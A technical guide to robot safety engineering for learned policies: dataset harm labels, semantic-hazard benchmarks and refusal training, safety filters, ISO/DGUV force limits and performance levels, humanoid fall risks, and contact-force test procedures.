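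The builder should move bad episodes into a separate set and keep a label record for each. The builder can then use these episodes to train the harm score, pair them with good attempts for comparison, or keep them as test cases.

If a dataset has too few failures, its developers can stage some. Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded mostly safe driving with some deliberate mistakes, trained a simulator on the recordings, and then drove off the road in that simulator to produce more examples. For real robots, they suggest controlled failures, such as dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. To stage hazardous contact with a person, a robot could press on an instrumented dummy hand.

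Staged failures can teach the wrong cue, though. When the researchers changed the colours of both the grass and the road, the car drove much worse, probably because the reward had linked safety to colour. A robot trained only on clips of harm to one grey rubber hand may not recognise harm to a real hand, so the staged clips should vary the hand, sleeve and lighting.

Force is also often missing from demonstrations. An operator steering a robot from across the room may not feel it touch someone. *TacClip* (2026), a paper on a clip-on force sensor for bare fingers, notes that recordings of images or movement alone can omit forces essential to the task. Two recordings of a robot helping someone stand could show the same arm path even if the arm carried 20 N in one and 200 N in the other. Xu and colleagues warn that position data can also mislead if a person was pushing on the robot during recording,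 because the same commands will move it differently once the person lets go.

Pooling datasets makes these gaps harder to see. Li and colleagues note that the Open X-Embodiment collection combines demonstrations from 21 institutions, and that robot models often learn from sources nobody has vetted. If one laboratory deletes collisions and another keeps them without labels, a clip with no harm label could be safe, or nobody may have checked it.

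### Towards a standard for datasets

A shared standard could at least require each dataset to state which of these gaps it has. Zhang and colleagues call for curated datasets that record contact with several kinds of sensor, and for standard measures of force and violations. ISO's robotics committee recently set up a working group, WG16, on humanoid robot datasets. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin expects the group to begin seriously discussing data criteria for the safety and reliability of humanoids that use AI.

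These five studies provide little evidence from robots on which labels matter most. Kazantzidis, Nayak, Lyu and their colleagues worked with simulated cars, vehicles and cans, while Wang, Xu and their colleagues used real robot arms. None of the studies measured whether better labels lead to less hazardous contact with people. A builder could test this by training the same policy with and without harm labels and comparing the forces on a dummy hand.

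Until such results exist, a standard could start with facts that are easy to record: whether anyone measured force and with which sensor, whether the operator could feel contact, and how many failed episodes the collectors removed. The number removed matters because a dataset may show no injuries either because the robot was gentle or because the collectors deleted the episodes in which someone was hurt.

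## Handling hazards that depend on the instruction, the object and the person

A robot can hand over a cup of bleach with the same motion it uses for a cup of water. Training that measures only force and speed does not teach it to treat the two cups differently. A semantic hazard is a danger that depends on the instruction, object or person involved, not just the motion.

Suppose the robot holds out a cup and its gripper brushes the other person's fingers with a force of 5 N.

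| | To an adult | To a toddler |
|---|---|---|
| Cup of water | Harmless | Usually harmless |
| Cup of bleach | Safe only if the adult knows what it is and wants it for cleaning | Never safe |

The force is the same in all four cases and far below DGUV's clamping limit of 140 N for an adult's hand. Lowering the limit to 1 N would not stop the robot from handing over the bleach. A minimum distance doesn't help either, because a handover requires the robot to come close to the person.

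The robot also needs information that one camera image may not contain. Bleach in a cup looks much like water, so the robot needs a record of which bottle the liquid came from. If someone says "give her the cup", the danger depends on who "her" refers to.

### Safe tasks and their unsafe twins

A robot may fail to complete a dangerous task because it recognised the danger or because it is clumsy. To tell these apart, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulated scenarios that share the same type of motion, setting and starting positions but differ in the object or its destination. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one version and on a stove in the other.

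The 51 scenarios cover food, property, chemical, privacy, fire, personal and electrical hazards. The researchers derived these categories from the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and a Google DeepMind report. Some scenarios, such as throwing away a ring or exposing a confidential document, don't involve injury.

For the main experiment, the team chose ten pairs and four vision-language-action models. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only, then ran about 150 safe and 150 unsafe attempts per pair. A robot can carry out nearly all of a dangerous task and then drop the object, so they also recorded whether it reached a position where harm was imminent. The table shows averages over the ten pairs.

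| Model | Safe task completed | Unsafe task completed | Harm imminent or completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π₀ | 36% | 33% | 61% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed the fewest unsafe tasks, but it could hardly do the safe ones either. Fine-tuning on safe tasks made the models more dangerous as well as more capable. Early in training, π₀ never managed to put a harmful object in a drinking glass. By the end, it did so in 34% of attempts, although its training included no unsafe instructions. Imitation learning taught it how to put objects in glasses without teaching it which objects are unsafe to put there.

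The models were trained only on the safe versions, so the pairs aren't perfectly matched. NORA reached the final stage in 68% of safe attempts and 50% of unsafe ones. That gap could reflect some avoidance of unsafe tasks, or only unfamiliar objects and instructions. But π₀ showed no such avoidance when handing objects to a baby, reaching the final stage in 92% of safe attempts and 94% of unsafe ones.

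The researchers then ran π₀ on a real Franka Panda arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby, a disconnected power strip and an unlit cigarette. Across five kinds of task, with 100 trials per instruction, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. When the task was handing objects to the baby, it completed 89% of the safe tasks and 82% of the unsafe ones.

### Checking before acting

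Chen and colleagues tested two remedies. One leaves the policy unchanged and adds a separate vision-language model to check planned actions. The model receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, and returns a risk score and a verdict. If the verdict is to refuse, the robot holds still and may open its gripper.

The results below are for Qwen3-VL-32B, the larger of the two checkers they compared.

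| Hazard | Unsafe tasks caught | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The checker gave throwing away valuables a risk score of only 0.1 out of 1. Nobody gets hurt in that case, but the checker can stop only what its underlying model rates as harmful. The chemical hazards it missed are more worrying, because bleach in a cup is a chemical hazard.

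Much of the detection depended on the wording of the instruction. With text alone, the checker caught 92% of unsafe tasks but wrongly refused 25% of safe ones. Adding the image reduced these figures to 83% and 14%. With the image alone, it caught only 24% of unsafe tasks. An instruction such as "hand over the cup", which doesn't mention bleach, would therefore lack the clue that the checker relied on most.

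### Training the robot to refuse

The other remedy is to train the policy itself to refuse unsafe instructions. A program generates demonstrations in which the robot receives an unsafe instruction, approaches the work area and returns to its resting position before harm is imminent. Chen and colleagues mixed these refusals with an equal number of safe demonstrations.

In simulation, π₀'s rate of completing unsafe tasks fell from 33% to 4%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. The share of unsafe attempts that reached the final stage fell from 61% to 6%. On the real arm, unsafe completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

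These are large improvements, but the refusals and the tests came from the same set of scenarios. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to refuse hazards its builder has thought of, but not that a robot trained to keep forks out of sockets would also refuse to give bleach to a toddler.

Most of the remaining failures in simulation were in pairs whose safe and unsafe versions looked and sounded almost alike, including handing objects to a baby. The real arm did better on that task, with no unsafe handovers in 100 trials, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

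Refusing harmful instructions also can't prevent harm that arises while a robot follows a harmless one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, searched for simulated situations in which six vision-language-action models behaved unsafely while following ordinary instructions. The average rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9% for the weakest model to 95.5%. A learned guard that monitors a model's internal signals reduced the rate by up to 59.5%. These results suggest that a deliberate search for failures will find many. Because the team searched for such failures, the rates don't predict how often a robot would be unsafe in a normal kitchen.

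### Turning injury records into questions

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used hospital records of injuries at home, together with images, to build the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. For some questions, they modified real images to include something undesirable and paired each with a good or bad instruction, according to TensorFlow's *asimov_multimodal_auto_val* (2025). A model must judge whether the instruction is desirable in that scene. The best result matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time.

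The second version, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), also tests whether models understand the effects of an action. It draws on 2023 reports from about 100 US emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A language model turns each report into a short scenario and proposes an action, such as telling the grandmother. The tested model then has to predict the most likely injury, how severe it would be, how the action changes the risk, and how severe the injury would be after the action.

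Other parts of the benchmark use generated videos, or images in which the model must point to objects the robot can handle within stated limits. The scores date from September 2025.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury, from text | 92.3%, average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Recognise a severe risk, from text | 88.7%, average of the same models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74%, top score |
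| Judge the severity after the action | 66%, top score |
| Find the last moment to intervene in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were better at recognising a danger than at working out how an action would affect it, which a robot needs to do. Their accuracy at recognising risks was also lower with video than with text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop, but Google's models had generated the scenarios and videos, which may have favoured it.

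Jindal and colleagues had five people answer each text question and removed scenarios on which the five disagreed too much. This makes the scoring fairer, but it also excludes the debatable cases, such as a nine-year-old asking for a kitchen knife to help with dinner.

In July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a newer model for directing robots. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also reports that the model stopped a humanoid when someone was near and resumed work once the area was clear. These are the company's own tests, and a successful stop doesn't show how often the model would miss someone.

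*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe tool calls, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. This is closer to real use than multiple-choice questions because the model's answer determines what the robot does next.

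### Knowing the danger and acting on it

A model that can explain why a plan is dangerous may still produce that plan. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the models that planned robot tasks, but 40.99% of its runs were both successful and unsafe. RoboBrain2.0, a model designed for robots, had a higher safety rate than GPT-5, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

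The gap may be wider in models that output movements directly. Chen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on actions suppresses the underlying model's knowledge of danger, or fails to connect that knowledge to movement. They cite their checker's success at recognising electrical and fire hazards, but the checker was a separate model, so its success doesn't show that the policies ever had the same knowledge. A builder could test this by asking the model the same safety questions before and after fine-tuning on robot data, and comparing its answers with what the robot does.

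### Written rules for robots

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model is given before it evaluates an instruction. Sermanet and colleagues generated such rules automatically from real-world data. They also studied how to amend the rules automatically and whether to make them specific or universal. The rule "never give a cleaning product to a child" is easy to apply but doesn't cover a button battery. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human, covers both hazards, but the model must infer that swallowing a battery causes injury.

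Models also break specific rules. In the pointing test, the instructions stated the robot's limits, such as being unable to lift anything over 20 kilograms, but every model still pointed to forbidden objects in more than a third of cases. Letting models reason for longer generally helped, especially the smaller ones. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Google robotics model on 200 examples that listed each object, marked whether that object met the rule and only then gave an answer. This model had the lowest violation rate of all the models tested, so practice in applying rules may help more than better wording.

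A programmer can instead write rules in a formal language and have a separate program enforce them. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes two such systems, which monitor the robot and block forbidden behaviour. A rule might prevent the gripper from releasing anything marked "toxic" within reach of anyone marked "child". The program can apply this rule in a fraction of a second, and an inspector can read it. But something, usually another learned model, still has to mark the object as toxic and the person as a child.

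### Where to put the judgement

A large reasoning model can recognise dangers nobody listed, and developers can easily replace it with a better one without retraining the policy. But it adds delay, and HazardArena's checker missed 27% of chemical hazards. Training the policy itself to refuse unsafe instructions, or to keep harm under a limit as SafeVLA does, avoids that delay, but nobody can read the resulting network to find out which hazards it covers. Formal rules are the easiest of the three to inspect but the least flexible.

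The builder of a home robot can choose safeguards for each hazard based on how severe and foreseeable it is. Formal rules suit the few grave hazards that are easy to describe, such as giving toxic liquids to children. Refusal training can cover the longer list of known hazards, and a reasoning model can check for anything else before the robot picks up an object. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends a similar combination of a reasoning model for semantic safety and separate low-level controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force.

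Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. But the holes can line up if all the layers depend on the same camera. When a sofa hides the toddler from that camera, the formal rule, the trained policy and the reasoning model all treat the adult as the only person in the room.

### Delay, false refusals and stopping halfway

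Li and colleagues point out that a correct decision can be useless if it comes too late. Each check in HazardArena took about 3.0 seconds with the 32-billion-parameter model and 1.2 seconds with a model a tenth that size. To avoid slowing every movement, the system ran a check at the start of the task and then about every 20 steps, and used the latest verdict in between. At two steps per second, the rate of the real arm's policy, a verdict could be ten seconds old before the next check began, which is enough time for a toddler to cross a room.

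The builder can reduce this problem by choosing when to check. Waiting three seconds before picking up a bottle and pausing again before letting go of it have little downside. A delay matters more while pouring. Hansen and Xu tested how well Gemini Robotics ER 2 finds the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and found an average error of 0.96 seconds, long enough to overfill a cup.

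False refusals become a serious problem when real dangers are rare. In HazardArena, the checker caught 77% of unsafe tasks and wrongly refused 10% of safe ones, averaged over the seven categories. If it performed the same way where one request in 1,000 is dangerous, it would refuse about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one it received, and still miss nearly a quarter of the dangerous ones. The false refusal rate would probably be lower in practice, because HazardArena's safe tasks are designed to resemble dangerous ones. But even at 1%, the robot would wrongly refuse about ten requests in 1,000, and its owner might start rewording requests or switch the checker off.

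Asking a question is often better than refusing. If an adult wants the bleach, the robot can ask what it's for and bring it in its labelled bottle rather than in a cup. The robot must ask a responsible adult, because a three-year-old will confirm that he wants the drink without understanding that it's dangerous.

A robot that stops halfway through a task can create a new hazard. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* criticises safeguards that simply abort the task, because many household dangers appear only after a harmless task has begun. Suppose the grandson runs up while the robot is carrying hot tea to his grandmother. If the robot freezes, the mug may stay within his reach, and if it opens its gripper, as HazardArena's refusal allows, the tea may land on him. The robot should instead move the mug away from him and put it down out of his reach. The paper proposes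 giving robots ready-made skills for resolving such hazards so that they can still finish the task.

The refusals in HazardArena's training data end with the arm back in its resting position. That works if the gripper is empty, but a robot already holding a cup of bleach also needs a safe place to put it. The builder should specify how a refusal ends in each phase of the hazard table and include those endings in the refusal demonstrations. When the robot helps the grandmother stand, any refusal should come before she puts her weight on its arms. After that, the only safe ways to stop are to finish the lift or lower her back into the chair.

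## Adding protection that does not depend on the learned policy

Rewards, constraints and refusal training make a policy less likely to hurt someone, but they don't stop the arm when the policy makes a mistake. Hardware that can't push hard, monitored limits on force and speed, and a way to free a trapped person still help when that happens. A balancing robot also needs protection against falls.

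### Why a trained policy doesn't count as protection

A safety function, such as a monitored speed limit, must meet a stated reliability. DGUV doesn't let people measuring a collaborative robot's contact forces rely on limits that aren't safety functions. They must switch those limits off for the measurement or assume the highest possible force, speed and reach.

A learned habit of slowing down near hands is an unrated limit of this kind. Suppose a policy always approaches a palm on a bench at 0.30 m/s, but the arm's safety functions permit 1 m/s. For a 12-kilogram arm, the collision model predicts a force of about 285 N at 0.30 m/s and 950 N at 1 m/s, and the assessor has to use the higher figure.

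Trials alone can hardly show that a learned policy is reliable enough. In simulation, Mulkana and colleagues' best policy exceeded 50 N once in 1,000 attempts, which at one pickup a minute would be about once every 17 hours. DGUV requires a safety function to have less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this by trials with 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours without a failure, and the count would restart if the policy were retrained. Agility's entire fleet of humanoids had logged just over 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

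### Performance level d, category 3

DGUV's 2017 sheet requires safety functions to meet "performance level d, category 3" under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems. The builder should check this against the default levels in ISO 10218-2.

Performance levels are bands of failure rates, labelled from a (the least reliable) to e (the most reliable). Level d means an average probability of dangerous failure between one in 10 million and one in a million per hour, according to both the industrial controls maker IDEC and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to protect people, for example if a speed monitor no longer detects that the arm is moving too fast.

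A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running for one robot, but 500 robots that each work 20 hours a day run for 3.65 million hours a year. Somewhere in that fleet, a safety function at the weak end of level d could fail dangerously almost four times a year. Someone would get hurt only if the robot also did something dangerous within reach of a person before anyone noticed the fault.

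Pilz, another maker of safety controls, defines the category as how well a system resists faults and what it does once one occurs. In category 3, according to the reference article *ISO 13849*, two active channels monitor each other and the system regularly checks its output devices. For example, a speed monitor might have two processors that each calculate the arm's speed and can each stop the arm if the other processor breaks.

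According to IDEC, the factors that determine a system's performance level include its circuit structure, the average time before its parts fail dangerously, and the share of faults it detects. These three factors do not measure how often a working camera and neural network miss a crouching child. A computer rated to level d can therefore run a people detector that is far less reliable than the computer itself.

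### Hardware and the four collaborative methods

ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, puts safe design first, technical protective measures second and organisational measures last. Safe design comes first because it needs no software to work. A gripper whose motor can't produce more than 140 N stays within DGUV's clamping force limit for the hand whatever the policy commands, although a narrow edge could still exceed the pressure limit.

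Arms and loads should also be light, with rounded or padded surfaces. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for contact with people, because their inertia normally makes the force and pressure exceed the limits.

A spring between the arm and the gripper reduces the contact force further. In the collision model, a stiffness of 5 N/mm would cut the force on a palm against a bench from 285 N to about 71 N at 0.30 m/s. The spring needs about 14 mm of travel to do this, and it does not cushion the impact of the gripper's own mass.

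Compliant joints work on the same principle. Some contain a physical spring, while others use a motor controller that imitates one, as in Lu and colleagues' hugging robot. The imitated spring depends on sensors and software, so the builder can rely on it in a measurement only if it is a safety function. Mulkana and colleagues note that this type of control does not formally guarantee a maximum force, and that its behaviour depends on how stiff the person's hand is.

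ISO/TS 15066 describes four methods of technical protection for robots that share a space with people, and an arm that takes screws from a worker's palm could use all of them.

| Method | What the robot does | Use in the screw task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated stop | Stands still while someone is in the shared space | The worker refills the screw box |
| Hand guiding | Moves only as a person steers it by hand | The worker shows it a new handover position |
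| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows or stops before anyone can reach it | The arm swings back to the box |
| Power and force limiting | Keeps moving, but within the contact limits | The gripper takes the screw |

Only power and force limiting allows a robot to touch someone while it moves under its own control. It normally needs three monitored limits. A force or torque limit detects that the arm has hit something. The arm takes time to react, so a speed limit has to keep the impact acceptable until it does. A position limit keeps the arm away from the head and neck.

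All three limits are settings, so someone can change them by mistake. DGUV says that nobody should be able to switch them off or change them in a way that creates a hazard. If the robot uses a learned policy, the builder should also prevent the policy and its software updates from changing these settings.

### Stopping the robot and freeing a trapped person

An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time, so it is a backup for the other measures. DGUV requires enough stop devices, all within easy reach. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with the safety company FORT Robotics on a portable pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately. But the robot in Shaoxing kicked the controller out of the engineer's hand, and in a large fleet, the person with the pendant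 also has to be looking at the right robot.

Stopping a robot arm doesn't free a trapped hand, because the brakes usually hold the arm in place. If the robot has a brake release for this purpose, the builder should check that someone with a trapped hand can reach it with the other, and that the arm doesn't sink onto the trapped hand when the brakes open. If the builder can't prevent clamping altogether, DGUV wants it limited to the person's hands and arms.

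Organisational measures include training, good lighting, a non-slip floor and supervised access for visitors. They come last because they depend on people following them every day. A family with a toddler can provide very few of these measures, so a home robot must rely more on its design and technical protection.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is a program that checks each action the policy commands and changes or blocks it if it would break a safety condition. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

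rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the model is right and the robot does what the filter commands, h never becomes negative.

Suppose an arm must stay 0.3 metres from someone's face. Then h is the current distance minus 0.3 metres, and with α at 2 per second the arm may approach a person who stands still at

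- 1.4 m/s from 1 metre away
- 0.4 m/s from 0.5 metres away
- 0 m/s from 0.3 metres away.

A person can still make h negative by leaning forward, so a practical filter also has to account for the person's speed, as the separation formula does.

Mulkana and colleagues built their filter on kinetic energy instead of distance. They set the limit at 0.30 joules and the effective mass of the arm and gripper at 0.93 kilograms, so that

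h = 0.30 − ½ × 0.93 × v²

The filter then handles each command in four steps:

1. It converts the movement that the policy outputs into a velocity.
2. Every 4 milliseconds, it mixes about 47% of the new command with 53% of the previous smoothed one, which removes fast jitter.
3. It calculates the highest permitted speed, √(2 × 0.30/0.93), or 0.80 m/s.
4. It passes slower commands unchanged and scales faster ones down to 0.80 m/s in the same direction.

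The finished filter is a speed limit, so it reduces a command of 1.2 m/s to 0.80 m/s. As printed, the algorithm checks the commanded speed rather than the measured speed, so it wouldn't detect an arm moving faster than commanded.

The researchers tested the filter in 100 simulated attempts with random variation in the policy's actions. Without it, the arm kept oscillating slightly and sometimes sped up late in the approach. Smoothing alone reduced the jitter, but some commands still exceeded the energy limit. With both smoothing and the energy cap, the energy decayed steadily.

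A filter like this doesn't require retraining the policy, and an engineer can prove that it caps the commanded speed without knowing anything about the neural network. But the proof doesn't show that the computer running the filter is reliable, and under DGUV's rule an unrated filter would be off during the force measurement. Since the filter is effectively a speed limit, the builder can also set 0.80 m/s in the arm's rated speed monitor. The monitor would stop the arm at any higher speed, and the filter would keep commanded speeds low enough that this rarely happened.

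### Does 0.30 joules guarantee 50 newtons?

Mulkana and colleagues state that the energy limit guarantees a contact force of no more than 50 N. They reason that force depends on how quickly momentum changes, so limiting the energy also limits the force. But that rate also depends on how abruptly the hand stops the gripper, which the filter can't control.

The paper doesn't calculate the force for a hand of known stiffness. The spring model gives a rough answer, with DGUV's stiffness of 75 N/mm. If a hand against a bench absorbs all the energy, the peak force is

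F = √(2 × 75,000 × 0.30) ≈ 212 N

That is more than four times the supposed guarantee. Even if the hand weighs 0.5 kilograms and can move freely, as in the simulation, the model gives about 125 N. To keep the force on a hand against a bench at 50 N, the limit would have to be about 0.017 joules, which corresponds to 0.19 m/s.

A peak of 212 N would still be within DGUV's 280 N impact limit for the hand, so the cap may be useful even though the guarantee fails. However, an effective mass of 0.93 kg looks low for an arm and gripper together. If the true value were above about 1.6 kg, a blow at 0.80 m/s would exceed 280 N. Like any limit on kinetic energy, the cap also does not limit steady pressure.

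In the team's trials with people, the measured forces stayed below 10 N. The energy cap is unlikely to be the reason, because in the same model 10 N corresponds to a contact speed of about 0.04 m/s for a hand on a bench and 0.06 m/s for a free hand, far below the speed at which the cap takes effect. The policy had probably learned to slow down before contact, and the researchers had also told participants to be careful. They compared the policy with and without the filter only in simulation, so the trials with people don't measure how much the filter contributed.

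### Robots that fall when they lose power

The stops described so far protect people only if a robot without power is harmless, but a humanoid can fall when its power is cut. Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres in a fall, it would release about 1,000 joules, more than 3,000 times the limit in Mulkana and colleagues' filter. Padding can't bring an impact with that much energy within the contact limits. The builder has to prevent the fall, lower the robot before cutting power or keep people out of the area where it could land.

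Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how an added safeguard created a new hazard. An earlier Digit had an external safety controller and would fall if it lost contact with it. Agility then put a safety controller on board, which can step in if the main computer has a software fault or makes a bad decision. It also added a "category 1" stop (a type of stop, unrelated to category 3 above). Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes this as a stop in which the motors keep their power while the machine slows down and lose it afterwards.

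A controlled stop like this needs working motors, a charged battery and a functioning balance controller. It can't help if a knee joint breaks. Agility says the onboard controller meets performance level d, but the company judged these measures insufficient and kept every deployed robot behind barriers. The robots' operating hours therefore provide little evidence about what happens when people walk close by.

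The German company Neura Robotics has a plan for when its 80-kilogram humanoid loses balance. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if the robot detects a fault, such as an unresponsive knee, it tries to recover and, if it can't, collapses onto itself (Mint carried the report). Folding up would shrink the area in which the robot could hit someone, but it would still fall on a toddler at its feet. This is the founder's description, not a test result, and the report doesn't explain how the robot would control its collapse if it lost all power at once.

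Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit 5, is designed to lower itself as a precaution when people come close. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the robot moves aside or stands still when it detects someone at a distance, and may sit down if they come very close. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, presents this as better than simply switching the robot off. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

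The video shows that the robot can sit down when it notices someone, but not how often it would fail to notice them. If sitting down took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 metres in that time. To finish sitting before the person came within 1.8 metres, its own height, the robot would have to detect them about 5 metres away, which is impossible if they step out from behind a shelf 2 metres away. Agility describes the aim as sharing a space "at a safe distance", so the robot isn't designed for handing things to people or helping them stand.

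A wheeled base that stands without active balancing removes most of the risk of falling. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in the base of its robots, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Journal that they "will not fall". That is plausible for ordinary driving, but not for every load. A 100-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 30 centimetres inside the edge of its base would tip if someone pulled on it at a height of 1.2 metres with more than about 245 N. Someone hauling themselves out of a chair could pull that hard. A wide, heavy base with brakes is still better than two legs for lifting people, because a power cut doesn't make it fall.

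### Separate safety computers

In Digit 5, a separate safety controller triggers the stop or crouch, according to techAU. The controller relies on software that runs on an Nvidia computer and detects people in camera images. The protection is independent of the policy that moves boxes, but it depends on another learned model.

That computer is part of Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware and software that NVIDIA (2026) announced in June. NVIDIA calls it the industry's first "full-stack" safety system for robots, but parts of the software were only in early access, and certification by outside bodies was still to come. The company's own accredited inspection laboratory prepares customers for that certification, but its inspections don't replace the final outside assessment.

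Amit Goel, who works on robotics at Nvidia, told the Wall Street Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. This would let a robot slow down for a person instead of stopping every time. It also makes it harder to keep the two independent, because one fault in a shared camera, chip or data link could disable both. The builder should work out what the robot would do if each shared part failed.

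Some of the sensing can come from outside the robot. FORT Robotics processes information from several sources to give a humanoid a person's location and pose. A ceiling camera could detect someone behind a shelf before the robot does. But the robot must be able to stop safely without that information, or a lost connection could make it fall.

Agility wants developers to measure how well a learned safety model performs and how it fails, and to keep checking it after deployment in case conditions change. Velagapudi describes the Nvidia computer as part of a safety case that the company is still building. Until Agility publishes how often its detector misses people, a buyer can't tell whether it is good enough to replace a barrier.

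### Filters that hide a bad policy

Suppose one policy commands more than 0.80 m/s in 1% of its steps and another does so in 60%. With the filter on, both arms stay at or below 0.80 m/s and may produce similar contact forces in a test. If the filter crashes or someone enters the wrong mass, the second policy is far more dangerous. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) makes the related point that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something went wrong earlier in its decisions.

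The builder should log how often the filter corrects the policy's actions and by how much. If corrections become more frequent or larger after an update, the new policy has a fault, even if no contact has exceeded a limit.

Mulkana and colleagues trained their policy without the filter and added it afterwards, both in simulated tests and on the real robot. Because the policy had to learn a gentle approach from the reward, it should keep most of that gentleness if the filter fails. The drawback is that, with the filter added, the arm no longer responds as it did in training. The arm became less accurate, and the more likely causes are the smoothing step or differences between the simulated and real arms. The researchers mention these, but they also say that the energy limit suppressed small corrections near the target. That is doubtful, because the limit leaves slow commands unchanged.

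Training with the filter on lets the policy adapt to it and makes practice on a real arm less dangerous. But training then doesn't discourage excessive commands. If reaching the screw sooner earns more reward, the policy can learn to command 2 m/s throughout, which the filter reduces to 0.80 m/s. The Lagrangian method would have a similar problem, because if the filter prevents every force above the limit, the recorded cost is zero, the multiplier falls to zero and training no longer discourages hard contact.

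One remedy is to keep the filter on and penalise each correction, for example by

β × |commanded velocity − filtered velocity|

where β sets the price. A command of 1.2 m/s would then cost 0.4β, and a steady command below 0.80 m/s would cost nothing. For constrained training, the cost can likewise count what the policy commanded instead of what the filter let through.

Mulkana and colleagues didn't compare these ways of training, so the case for the penalty rests on reasoning rather than measurements. The builder can test the trained policy in simulation with the filter switched off. If violations rise sharply, the policy depends on the filter and needs more training before it is used near a real hand.

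## Testing the robot before people share its space

Before the robot touches a person, the builder drives it into an instrumented dummy and measures how hard it presses. This test shows whether a contact stays within the limits, but not how often a learned policy will cause such contacts, which is much harder to establish.

### Measuring one contact

The measuring device imitates a body part. It has a spring-mounted plate with a soft pad and a pressure-sensitive film on top and a force sensor underneath. Vincent and Dossogne (2021), in *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications*, note that ISO/TS 15066 set limits but gave no specific guidance on testing. ISO (2023) published such guidance as ISO/PAS 5672, and COVR, an EU-funded project, offers free test protocols.

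The builder takes the test scenarios from the hazard list. DGUV suggests typical ones, such as a worker reaching in by reflex, leaning over to watch, clearing a fault or picking up a falling part. Each combination of tool, workpiece and safety settings needs its own test, according to COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021).

For a palm resting on a bench under the gripper, the DGUV and COVR instructions combine into this procedure:

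1. Fit the spring for the hand, 75 N/mm, and a rubber pad 7 mm thick.
2. Bolt the device where the hand would be, on a support at least 20 times as stiff as the spring, and turn it so that the gripper hits it squarely.
3. Warm the robot up for an hour with its real gripper and workpiece, and switch off every protective measure that isn't safety-rated.
4. Start the arm far enough back to reach full speed, and let it strike. Do this three times.
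5. Record the force at least 1,000 times a second and remove frequencies above about 100 Hz with a low-pass filter.
6. Compare the highest force in the first half second with the impact limit of 280 N, and the highest force after that with the clamping limit of 140 N.
7. Compare the highest pressure with the palm's clamping limit of 260 N/cm². The film stores only one peak, so it can't show whether the peak came early or late.

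A robot passes only if its highest reading is within the limit. In an example from COVR's *Test Mobile Platform for Collision with Fixed Object (Crush)* (2020), three tests gave 159, 145 and 165 N against a forearm limit of 160 N. The robot fails because of the 165 N reading, even though the average is 156 N.

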